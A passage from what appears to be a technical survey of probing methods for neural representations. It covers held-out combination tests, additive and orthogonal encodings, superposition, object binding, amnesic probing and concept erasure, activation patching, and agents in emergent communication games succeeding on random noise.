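The choice of what to freeze mattered even more. In the main experiment, the input word vectors were trained in both the pretrained and the random models, partly because the models had never seen the marker that separates the question from the sentence. In a stricter version, only that marker's vector and the probe were trained. The gap between pretrained and random models shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6 for the largest model and from 18.1 to 2.7 for the second largest. The two smallest models showed no significant gap, though Griffiths and Musolesi think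 that a single trainable vector may be too narrow a channel for the task at that size. Most of pretraining's apparent contribution therefore depended on adapting the inputs to the task, which a probe of a frozen representation is meant to exclude.

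## Probes tested on new combinations of familiar factors

Subtracting an untrained encoder's score shows what training contributed, but not whether the encoder represents the factors separately. A probe can test this if it is trained on some combinations of factors and tested on others. The one-hot encoder B in the toy example failed this test. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran it on vision models and varied how many combinations the probe was trained on.

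### From a quarter of the combinations to nearly all

Two properties of an image, such as shape and colour, have *n* values each, so their combinations form an *n* by *n* grid. The training images cover a diagonal band of the grid, in which each value appears in exactly *k* combinations, and the test images cover the remaining combinations.

One of the datasets, FSprites, contains custom-drawn irregular shapes. Each property has 14 values, so guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations for a linear probe and for a probe with two hidden layers of 512 units.

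| Frozen encoder (linear / two-layer probe) | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen | 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 59 / 55% | 67 / 65% | 75 / 75% | 79 / 82% |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 60 / 67% | 71 / 80% | 76 / 88% | 80 / 92% |
| DINOv2 | 68 / 70% | 78 / 83% | 84 / 91% | 86 / 95% |
| CLIP | 61 / 64% | 70 / 74% | 75 / 79% | 76 / 84% |

When the probe is trained on a quarter of the grid, the hidden layers help little, and on the first encoder they lower performance. With 93 per cent of the grid, they add between 3 and 12 points. A flexible probe can find a better rule than a linear probe, but it needs training on more combinations.

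Some of the errors may have nothing to do with the combinations being new. A linear probe that confuses two similar shapes will also confuse them in familiar colours, and the table gives no scores on familiar combinations for comparison. The reported scores are also biased upward, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately used the test combinations to choose the best point in training, to give the models the best chance of doing well.

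Their clearest evidence comes from networks they trained from scratch, with one linear output layer per property. When training covered between 25 and 75 per cent of the combinations, the output layers were right on only 60 to 80 per cent of the new ones. A new linear probe trained on the same features, but with all combinations included, was almost always right. The properties could therefore be decoded linearly from the features, but a rule learned from some combinations did not carry over reliably to the others.

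More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With three values per property and one combination per value, quadrupling the data still left accuracy 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Above 75 per cent coverage, accuracy on new combinations passed 90 per cent on most datasets, and the features had become close to *additive*.

### Why additive representations pass

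In an additive representation, each value of each factor has its own vector, and the network adds them up. For a ball with elasticity *e* and friction *f*,

$$h(e, f) = u_e + v_f$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough to construct a linear classifier that is correct for every combination. They assume that the vectors are as independent as possible, spanning 2*n* − 1 dimensions.

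For the 25 balls, the training set needs only ten combinations. Five have equal elasticity and friction, (0, 0) to (4, 4), and the others are (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0). The ball with elasticity 2 and friction 0 is not among them, but its representation follows from five that are:

$$h(2,0) = h(2,2) - h(1,2) + h(1,1) - h(0,1) + h(0,0)$$

If we write each term as a sum of its two vectors, everything cancels except *u*₂ + *v*₀. Similar chains give the other 14 missing balls, so ten combinations contain as much information as all 25. One combination per value would not be enough, because elasticity and friction would always change together.

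The published proof wrongly states that the ten equations determine the ten unknown vectors uniquely. Adding any fixed vector to every *u* and subtracting it from every *v* leaves every sum unchanged. The error is harmless because the shift also cancels in the missing combinations. The independence assumption is a bigger restriction. It requires nine dimensions for two factors with five values each, although encoder A is additive in two dimensions and a linear probe reads it perfectly. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when factors have many values.

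To measure how additive a real representation is, they average the vectors of all images that share a factor value, add up the averages for each image's values, and compute the share of variance that these sums explain. This measure is close to the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues, but it gives every value its own vector, so storing a factor on a curve no longer lowers the score.

Uselis and colleagues also applied the theorem's method to pretrained encoders, estimating the vectors from two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best encoder scored above 90 per cent for at least one property, but no encoder generalized perfectly. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape and orientation. Pretrained encoders are therefore partly additive, and more so for some properties than others.

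### Why the angle matters

The theorem guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but an ordinary probe may not find it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) asks what a representation must look like if ordinary probes are to generalize from any reasonable training set. It requires a probe to be right on all combinations and to give the same probabilities whichever of these sets it was trained on. For factors with two values and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the paper proves that the representation must be additive and that the changes produced by different factors must be at right angles to each other. In this setting, the two conditions are also sufficient.

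Problems can arise when the directions for two factors are not perpendicular. Suppose a ball with low elasticity and low friction has the representation (0, 0). High elasticity moves it by (1, 0) and high friction by (−1, 1), so a ball with both is at (0, 1). Elasticity is perfectly decodable because the two entries sum to 1 when it is high and 0 when it is low.

Now we train the probe without the ball that has both. On separable data, gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the vertical line where the first entry equals ½. The missing ball has a first entry of 0, so the probe wrongly classifies it as having low elasticity. If friction had moved the ball by (0, 1) instead, at right angles to the elasticity direction, the missing ball would have been at (1, 1), on the correct side of the boundary.

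An angle slightly wider than 90 degrees would still give correct answers, but with a smaller margin. The word "requires" in the paper's title therefore holds only under the strict demand for identical probabilities. Real encoders only approximate the ideal. Across CLIP, SigLIP (another model that matches images with text) and DINO, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of one vector per value explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for random baselines. The average cosine similarity between the directions of different factors, where 0 means a right angle, was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for a randomly initialized encoder.

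They then trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three datasets, the probes were more accurate when the encoder's features were more additive, and the random encoder scored low on both additivity and accuracy. However, the additivity score covers only the part of the representation that the probes read. If the probes were trained on every combination, this restriction would remove everything non-additive from encoder B and give it a perfect score.

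### A concept that the probe misses

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear probes can read *k* factors in all their combinations only if the representation has at least *k* dimensions, regardless of how many values each factor has. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so a probe can miss a concept that is present and has its own direction.

Suppose three concepts share two dimensions. Each concept is either on or off, and at most two are on at the same time. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (1, 2).

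| Active concepts | Representation |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 2) |
| A and B | (1, 1) |
| A and C | (2, 2) |
| B and C | (1, 3) |

All seven vectors are different, so a reader who knows the three directions can always work out which concepts are on. But no linear probe can detect B correctly in every case. The vector for C alone, (1, 2), is the midpoint of (1, 1) and (1, 3), which both contain B. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so a probe that detects B in both of those vectors will also wrongly detect it in C alone.

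Leaving out a combination can hide the problem. Without "A and B" in the training set, a probe can subtract twice the first entry from the second and predict B whenever the result exceeds ½. This rule is correct in all six training cases. For "A and B" the result is −1, so the probe fails to detect B in the one combination left out of training. The representation is perfectly additive, so the error comes from the linear probe.

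Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend searching for a sparse explanation of each representation instead. If the columns of a matrix *W*, called the *dictionary*, are the concept directions, one looks for the concept strengths *z* that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes high total strength, which in practice sets most concepts to zero. The FISTA algorithm solves this through repeated small corrections, starting over for each input. A sparse autoencoder instead estimates the answer in one step with a fixed network, so its estimates may depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

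The search has a single answer only if there are enough dimensions. If strengths could vary in the example above, (1, 1) could also mean A and C at half strength. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse inference needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. Both estimates set unknown constants to 1. In their simulations, the constant for sparse inference was nearer 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still below the 4,000 in a typical model.

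They simulated representations with 50 to 10,000 concepts and tested whether each method could detect one concept in combinations absent from training. FISTA with the true dictionary was right about 97 per cent of the time at every size. With a dictionary learned from data, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe at larger sizes. Sparse autoencoders were not consistently more accurate than the probe at any size.

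The explanation for the autoencoders' failure changed between versions of the paper. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the main problem is the one-step guess, and a proper search helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. According to the updated full text, however, the learned directions are wrong, and a better search over them does not close the gap. With 100 concepts, more data let classical dictionary learning recover the concepts almost perfectly, but did not do the same for the autoencoders.

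The simulation assumes sparse concepts that combine exactly linearly, so it shows what can happen in superposition but not how common the problem is. On text classification with features from the language model Gemma 2 2B, sparse inference averaged 95.8 per cent, the linear probe 95.6 and the autoencoder 94.6. These tests withheld no combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text.

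### Which shape is where

Additivity becomes a problem when a scene contains several objects. If an encoder adds up one vector for each feature it finds, a red circle beside a blue square has the same representation as a blue circle beside a red square. Probes for "contains red" and "contains a circle" could pass every held-out test, even though the vector doesn't indicate which object is red. Matching features to objects is called *binding*.

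Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate binding from the detection of features. Let *F* list the features present in a scene and *O* the objects, each defined by its features. The information about binding in a representation *h* is what it reveals about the objects beyond what it reveals about the features:

$$I(O; h \mid F) = I(O; h) - I(F; h)$$

If the two scenes above are the only ones and are equally likely, the feature list is the same in both, while the objects carry one bit of information, none of which the adding encoder captures.

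Huang and colleagues estimate these quantities with several kinds of probes. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute a vector, or token, for each, and many also have one summary token for the whole image. Probes recovered less than half of the information about which objects were present from the summary token, and most of what they recovered was in quadratic form, meaning that a probe has to multiply pairs of entries to read it. A simple attention probe recovered almost all of the information from the full set of patch tokens. The estimate of *I*(*O*; *h*) is a lower bound, as with any probe, but the estimate of the conditional measure is not, because it subtracts one estimate from another.

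*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found a similar pattern in DINOv2. Quadratic probes were clearly better than linear ones at detecting whether two patches belonged to the same object, even when this required distinguishing two identical cars. Someone who used only linear probes would have underestimated how much information about objects the model represents.

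Encoders can do even worse on tests that use no trained probe. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, gave 26 frozen encoders a picture of simple shapes and four candidates, one of which had the same shapes in the same positions. The colours were always different, so they did not help. The encoder's choice was the candidate whose representation had the highest cosine similarity to that of the query, and chance was 25 per cent. Barlow Twins, which trains an encoder to make its outputs uncorrelated, scored highest, at 44.6 per cent. The best DINOv2 model scored 30.2 per cent and the three CLIP models about 13.

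Chung and Kim describe the weak encoders as near chance, but 21 of the 26 were below it, and one scored only 9 per cent. An encoder that scores so far below chance must be responding to some difference between the candidates. The same DINOv2 model was right 74.6 per cent of the time when it only had to detect whether two pictures had the same arrangement, where chance was 50 per cent. Chung and Kim conclude that linear access to binding depends on how the encoder was trained. However, they did not train a linear probe, and their other readouts also relied on the distances between representations. Their result shows that binding has little influence on overall similarity in most encoders, but a trained probe might still find it.

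A common test gives CLIP an image of an orange square and a blue triangle with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. CLIP often cannot pick the right caption by its similarity to the image. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reproduces this failure and traces it to how CLIP compares images with text, not to its representation of either one. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) likewise reports that probes directed at part of an image can recover binding, meaning which features belong to which object, that a global readout recovers poorly.

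A probe can also fail to transfer when the factor is present in the representation. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that predict whether a coloured square is the left, middle or right one in a row. A probe trained on both of two layouts succeeded, so the order of the squares was linearly decodable. A probe trained on only one layout did not transfer to the other, apparently because absolute position was an equally good cue in its training set.

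### Family crests

*KamonBench* (Sproat and Peluchetti, 2026) tests held-out combinations from a much larger set of factor values. Sproat and Peluchetti generated 20,000 Japanese family crests from three factors: a motif such as a crab (3,513 values), a container such as a circle (36 values), and a modifier that shrinks, partly hides or multiplies the motif (six values). They trained networks to describe the crests, froze the networks, and trained a linear probe for each factor.

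The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on containers and modifiers. They were less accurate on motifs, especially in new combinations. The table shows motif accuracy on test crests, split by whether their pair of factors appeared in the training set. Sproat and Peluchetti trained VGG, an older type of image network, with and without masks that direct it to different parts of the crest.

| Network | New modifier and motif | Familiar modifier and motif | New container and motif | Familiar container and motif |
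|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 55.4% | 87.3% | 70.2% | 97.1% |
| VGG with masks | 9.1% | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63.8% |
| VGG without masks | 9.9% | 54.8% | 36.6% | 53.5% |

New modifiers hurt the probe's performance more than new containers do, plausibly because a modifier changes how the motif itself looks, while a container mostly surrounds it. Motif rarity may also account for part of the drop on new pairs. The 16,000 training crests contain fewer than five examples per motif on average, and a rare motif has fewer chances to occur with any given modifier or container, so new pairs will often involve motifs that the probe has hardly seen. A fair comparison would match familiar and new pairs by how often the motif occurred in training.

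The probe also missed information that the network could use. On the ordinary test set, the vision transformer named the motif correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent for a linear probe on its averaged features. In a separate experiment, Sproat and Peluchetti withheld some pairs of modifier and motif from training, and the transformer still described 90.0 per cent of crests with those pairs without error. They caution that a linear probe does not show what information the decoder uses or what a nonlinear model could extract.

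### Can held-out probes replace the message test?

Testing a linear probe on held-out combinations can answer most of the questions about the encoder that the message test was meant to answer. If a probe trained to read elasticity at some levels of friction remains accurate at others, the encoder represents elasticity in a form that does not depend on friction. This test requires no sender or schedule of receiver resets. It still requires an untrained encoder as a baseline, and a second score on new examples of familiar combinations to distinguish a factor that is hard to read from one whose encoding depends on the other factors.

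Kaszyński's ramp data already contain a suitable split, but a reader is trained on 80 per cent of the grid, which is an easier test than the lowest coverage in the FSprites table. One could train a probe for each property on the same 20 combinations, then on only ten, and compare the results with those of a sender and receiver trained on the same sets. Without that comparison, the high accuracy of his messages on new combinations is no evidence that communication revealed something a probe would have missed.

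A sender has an advantage over a linear probe because it can undo superposition or multiply features to recover a binding. A nonlinear probe can do this too, and researchers can test it on the same held-out combinations. If the message and the nonlinear probe both succeed where the linear probe fails, the message may have succeeded only because the sender can compute nonlinear functions.

Held-out probes cannot show whether a sender would separate the factors without labels that assign each to its own output, because that depends on the task and the training schedule as well as the encoder. Message tests are still the right way to study how codes that separate the factors develop, but they test only indirectly whether an encoder represents a factor consistently across combinations.

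## Information that can be read but that the model does not use

Tests on held-out combinations show how an encoder arranges its information, but not whether the network uses it. The encoder is usually one part of a larger network. In V-JEPA 2, for example, a *predictor* takes the encoder's output and predicts the representations of hidden parts of the video.

Let *h* be the representation and *g*(*h*) what the rest of the original network computes from it. A probe computes *p*(*h*), and a sender and receiver compute *r*(*s*(*h*)). Researchers attach these as side branches, so nothing they compute feeds into *g*. The network *uses* a property if changing that property in *h* changes *g*(*h*).

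Accuracy dropped when Kaszyński zeroed a symbol, which shows that his receiver relied on it, but zeroing the symbol does not change *g*(*h*). A message could therefore have separate symbols for mass ratio and restitution even if the V-JEPA 2 predictor uses neither property.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates the distinction with human vision. Activity across much of the visual system reveals the category of the object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person categorizes it.

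### Properties that training did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

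A probe with one hidden layer then had to tell past from present tense. On one LSTM encoder, its accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training, with chance at 50 per cent. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialised vectors, the figures were lower but still above chance, and again almost equal, at 63.1 and 63.8 per cent.

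They also trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less of this information, so spare capacity may be one reason networks retain irrelevant information.

These experiments infer that a network does not use a property from the fact that its task did not require it. They do not measure how the trained network's output responds when the property changes.

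### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured that response in BERT by deleting a property from its vectors and checking how well it still predicted words. Their removal method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from *h*. Its weights form a matrix *W*.
2. Delete the part of *h* that the classifier reads. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the rows of *W*, the new vector is

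$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Now *Wh*′ = 0, so the classifier gives every word the same scores.
3. Train another classifier on *h*′ and repeat until a new classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common class.
4. Pass the final vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Deleting any directions can lower accuracy, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. Another adds the correct label back as 32 extra numbers and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy then recovers, the missing label was enough to explain the drop.

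The table gives results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, word prediction was about 94 per cent accurate. A dependency label is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
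| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but is not used, though this finding holds for only one layer of BERT and one way of running it. The probe identified them well above the 59 per cent expected from always guessing the most common class, yet word prediction improved slightly when they were removed. In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its prediction accuracy was so high. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, removing the two kinds of boundary lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing boundaries from some middle layers also made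 predictions worse.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with its importance for word prediction. That comparison does not adjust for how easy each property is to guess. Always choosing the most common class is right 86 per cent of the time for named entities but 11 per cent for dependency labels. If we subtract each property's baseline from its probe accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction when INLP removes the property is 0.77. With only six properties, neither correlation is strong evidence, and the loss also depends on how many directions INLP deleted.

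### Removing less of everything else

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and compared INLP with two methods that delete few directions. *Mean projection* deletes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all other words. LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

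The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, which under this method means there is no evidence that the model uses those properties. The number of directions removed probably explains this. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, but the representation has only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deleted all of it. INLP's own directions presumably overlapped and left part of it intact.

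With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. BERT's last layer does use grammatical information, but the loss from removing dependency labels falls from 87 points in the original study to 15 or 7, so most of the original loss came from damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary experiment, for which the original data were unavailable.

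*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on *completeness* (*C*), how fully it changes the target property, and *selectivity* (*S*), how well it preserves other properties. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). An ordinary average would give too high a score to an intervention that does nothing, because such an intervention is perfectly selective.

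### Linear removal leaves nonlinear traces

All three removal methods delete only information that can be read linearly. That is enough at BERT's last layer, where the score of each candidate word is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, but earlier layers are followed by nonlinear ones, which may still use what remains. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible. Later layers made the property linearly readable again, and probes on them came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

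For example, suppose an encoder stores a ball's elasticity *e*, from 0 to 4, and its square. If we subtract everything that a linear regression on *e* can predict, the first entry becomes 0 and the second becomes *e*² − 4*e* + 2. A linear regression can no longer predict the elasticity, but the second entry still narrows it down to one or two values. If that entry is −1, for instance, *e* is 1 or 3.

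*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) reports large traces of this kind in networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier removed everything in the networks' representations that was linearly predictable from a molecule's chemical composition, then tried to predict the molecule's average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, from what remained. Linear probes had an R² of about 0. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, reached 0.68 to 0.95 across six models.

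Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes after this kind of removal. Linear probes suit the paper's question, which is how much information about a molecule's geometry remains linearly accessible. But the trees could not have predicted atomic mass from new molecules' representations unless some information about composition remained, so their scores also show that the removal was incomplete. This matters for concluding that a network does not use a property, because even if the output stays the same after the removal, later layers may be using the information that remains in nonlinear form.

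Elazar and colleagues called for nonlinear removal methods, and some now exist. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects vectors onto fewer dimensions and can bring the accuracy of nonlinear probes close to chance. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, but again risks deleting other information.

### Where in the network the information matters

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes, instead of deleting information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. For example, they might take the vector for a square from a run on an image with two objects and put it in the same place in a run on an image with only that square.

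In the middle layers, patching object vectors could change the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count from these vectors only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from object vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching them had no effect. This is partly because a standard vision transformer takes its answer from the summary token, so object vectors after the last layer cannot influence it.

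The count could be read from the summary token by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing to it. If so, earlier patches failed because the network overwrote them, and their failure does not show that the token was irrelevant.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied two-layer networks that predict closing brackets in strings such as ([{}]). Probes could partly read how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes used did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. Yet interventions on the vectors that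 determine where attention goes indicated that depth and distance help to direct it, so depth seems to have mattered in one part of the network even though it looked unused in another.

A model can also use information only to some degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2 9B and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only two of the top 16 features were on both lists.

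Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the figures were 12.2 per cent for the shared features, 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features and 1.0 per cent for random ones. The probe-only features therefore had far more effect than random ones and only modestly less than the shared features, even though the shared features were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them.

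A direction can also affect a model's output without being readable. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-VL-8B. The direction with the strongest effect on the output identified which of two tasks the model was doing only 54.0 per cent of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

*The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network that predicts the next state of a simulated physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy with an R² of about 1, but setting the decoded direction to another realistic value changed the next prediction no more than editing a random direction did. The network does not need to calculate the energy, because the current positions and velocities determine the next state. However, the test edited only one direction, and a network with several copies of the energy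 might be unaffected by a change to one of them.

### Interventions inside V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues intervened in V-JEPA 2 but measured the effects mostly with probes. The accuracy of their probes for telling possible from impossible events rose from near chance to roughly 85 to 95 per cent about a third of the way through the encoder, then declined towards the output. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found a later peak on other benchmarks. On one, accuracy for V-JEPA 2 rose from 51.6 per cent at a quarter of the depth to 86.3 per cent at the final layer. The layer where the information is most readable therefore depends on the test, so it is a poor guide to where the network uses that information.

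In one intervention, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby parts of the video in the layers around the one-third mark.

| Attention blocked | Direction of motion, R² | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within three time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Close in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The small effect on image classification shows that the damage was mostly specific to information about change over time. However, "nearby" is a loose description of the second row, because the encoder divides a clip into eight time steps and a patch near the middle could attend to only one of them. The damage also differed between the two physical abilities, as the judgment of possible events fell almost to chance while direction remained readable. The attention that Joseph and colleagues blocked helps the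 encoder construct both kinds of information, but this does not show what V-JEPA 2 then does with either.

Their edits to the direction of motion have the same limit. In one version, they steered with probes trained on one set of videos and measured the result with a new probe trained on another. With 20 steering probes, the average distance from the target direction fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. The separate probe tests whether the edits changed the encoded direction, but V-JEPA 2's own predictor played no part in the test. They also trained new predictors on the output of each encoder layer, and those trained on the middle layers were best at detecting impossible events. Even the predictor trained on the first layer did well, probably because, as they note, it was learning too.

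Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, claims more on weaker evidence. Alam trained a probe for impossible events on layer 5 of VideoMAE, another video encoder, and then added a multiple α of the probe's own weight vector *w*, scaled to length 1, to the representation. The same probe measured success:

$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = w \cdot h + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

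A large enough α must therefore make the probe classify every video as impossible, whether or not VideoMAE uses that direction. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect and took this as evidence of where the physics is located. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes to later layers could not affect its output.

V-JEPA 2's original predictor would allow a direct test. One could edit every component of the encoder's representation of a ball's direction of motion, run the predictor, and check whether it predicts the representation of a ball moving in the new direction. For Kaszyński's collisions, one could remove the mass ratio from the features and check whether this worsens predictions of what follows the impact more than removing an equal number of random feature directions does. If it did not, even with nonlinear removal, his senders would be transmitting a property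 that V-JEPA 2 encodes but does not need for its own predictions.

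## Agents that communicate successfully about random noise

Kaszyński's receiver needs information about elasticity and friction because every question is about one of them. In many communication games, the receiver only has to pick the right picture out of several, and the sender can help it do so without describing what the picture shows. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, showed this with a sender and receiver that learned from photographs and then did almost as well when given random numbers instead.

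### Two pictures and one symbol

They rebuilt a game from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016). The photographs show 463 kinds of object, and VGG, a frozen image classifier, turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. In every round, the two agents get pictures of two different kinds of object. The sender is told which is the target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 100. The receiver gets the pictures in random order and has to choose the target, so guessing is right half the time. Each agent first passes these numbers through its own trainable layer, and so develops its own representation of the pictures.

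In the same-image version, both agents see the same two photographs. In the different-image version, the receiver sees other photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a different beaver. Lazaridou and colleagues introduced the second version to keep the agents from relying on details of a particular photograph.

Communication almost always succeeded in the original experiments, and the symbols seemed to have some meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then measured *purity*, the share of objects that belonged to the most common category (such as mammals or weapons) in their group. With 100 symbols available, purity was 41 per cent in the same-image game and 45 per cent in the different-image game. They took the small rise as a sign of more general meanings. But purity for randomly assigned symbols also rose, and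 the gap between the two shrank from 23 percentage points to 21. With ten symbols, the gap grew from 17 points to 19.

### Agreement between the agents

Bouchacourt and Baroni looked at the agents' representations instead of the symbols. They used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience for comparing two sets of vectors that may have different lengths and unrelated axes. One computes the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures within each set, then the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities:

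$$\mathrm{RSA}(r, r') = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(\cos(r_i, r_j),\; \cos(r'_i, r'_j)\right)$$

Suppose the similarities between VGG's features are 0.9 for a dog and a wolf, 0.2 for the wolf and a telephone, and 0.1 for the dog and the telephone. If the sender's similarities for the same pairs are 0.5, 0.0 and −0.3, the order is the same, so RSA is 1.

In the same-image game, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. The RSA score between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but each agent's score with the VGG features was only 0.33. In the different-image game, only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. In those runs, the agents scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input.

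The similarity between photographs of the same kind of object fell from 1.94 standard deviations above the average in the VGG features to 0.57 above it in the sender's representation. For two photographs of avocados it fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while for a cabin in a field and a telephone it rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These changes are the opposite of what should happen if the low score with the input had a harmless cause, such as the agent no longer representing the differences between dogs because it never has to tell them apart. Photographs of the same kind of object should then become more alike.

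The drift from the input is less clearly tied to successful communication in the different-image game, because agents that failed to learn the game ended up just as far from the input, with scores of 0.36 and 0.34.

### Noise in place of photographs

For the noise test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the VGG features with vectors of random numbers, so the agents' input was unrelated to any picture. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the best run of each game.

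| Trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different images of the same object scored higher on noise than on the game they were trained to play. The noise test is easier in one respect, because both agents receive the same input. Two different noise vectors cannot show the same object, so there is no noise version of the different-image game. The noise score of 87 is therefore best compared with the same-input score of 98.

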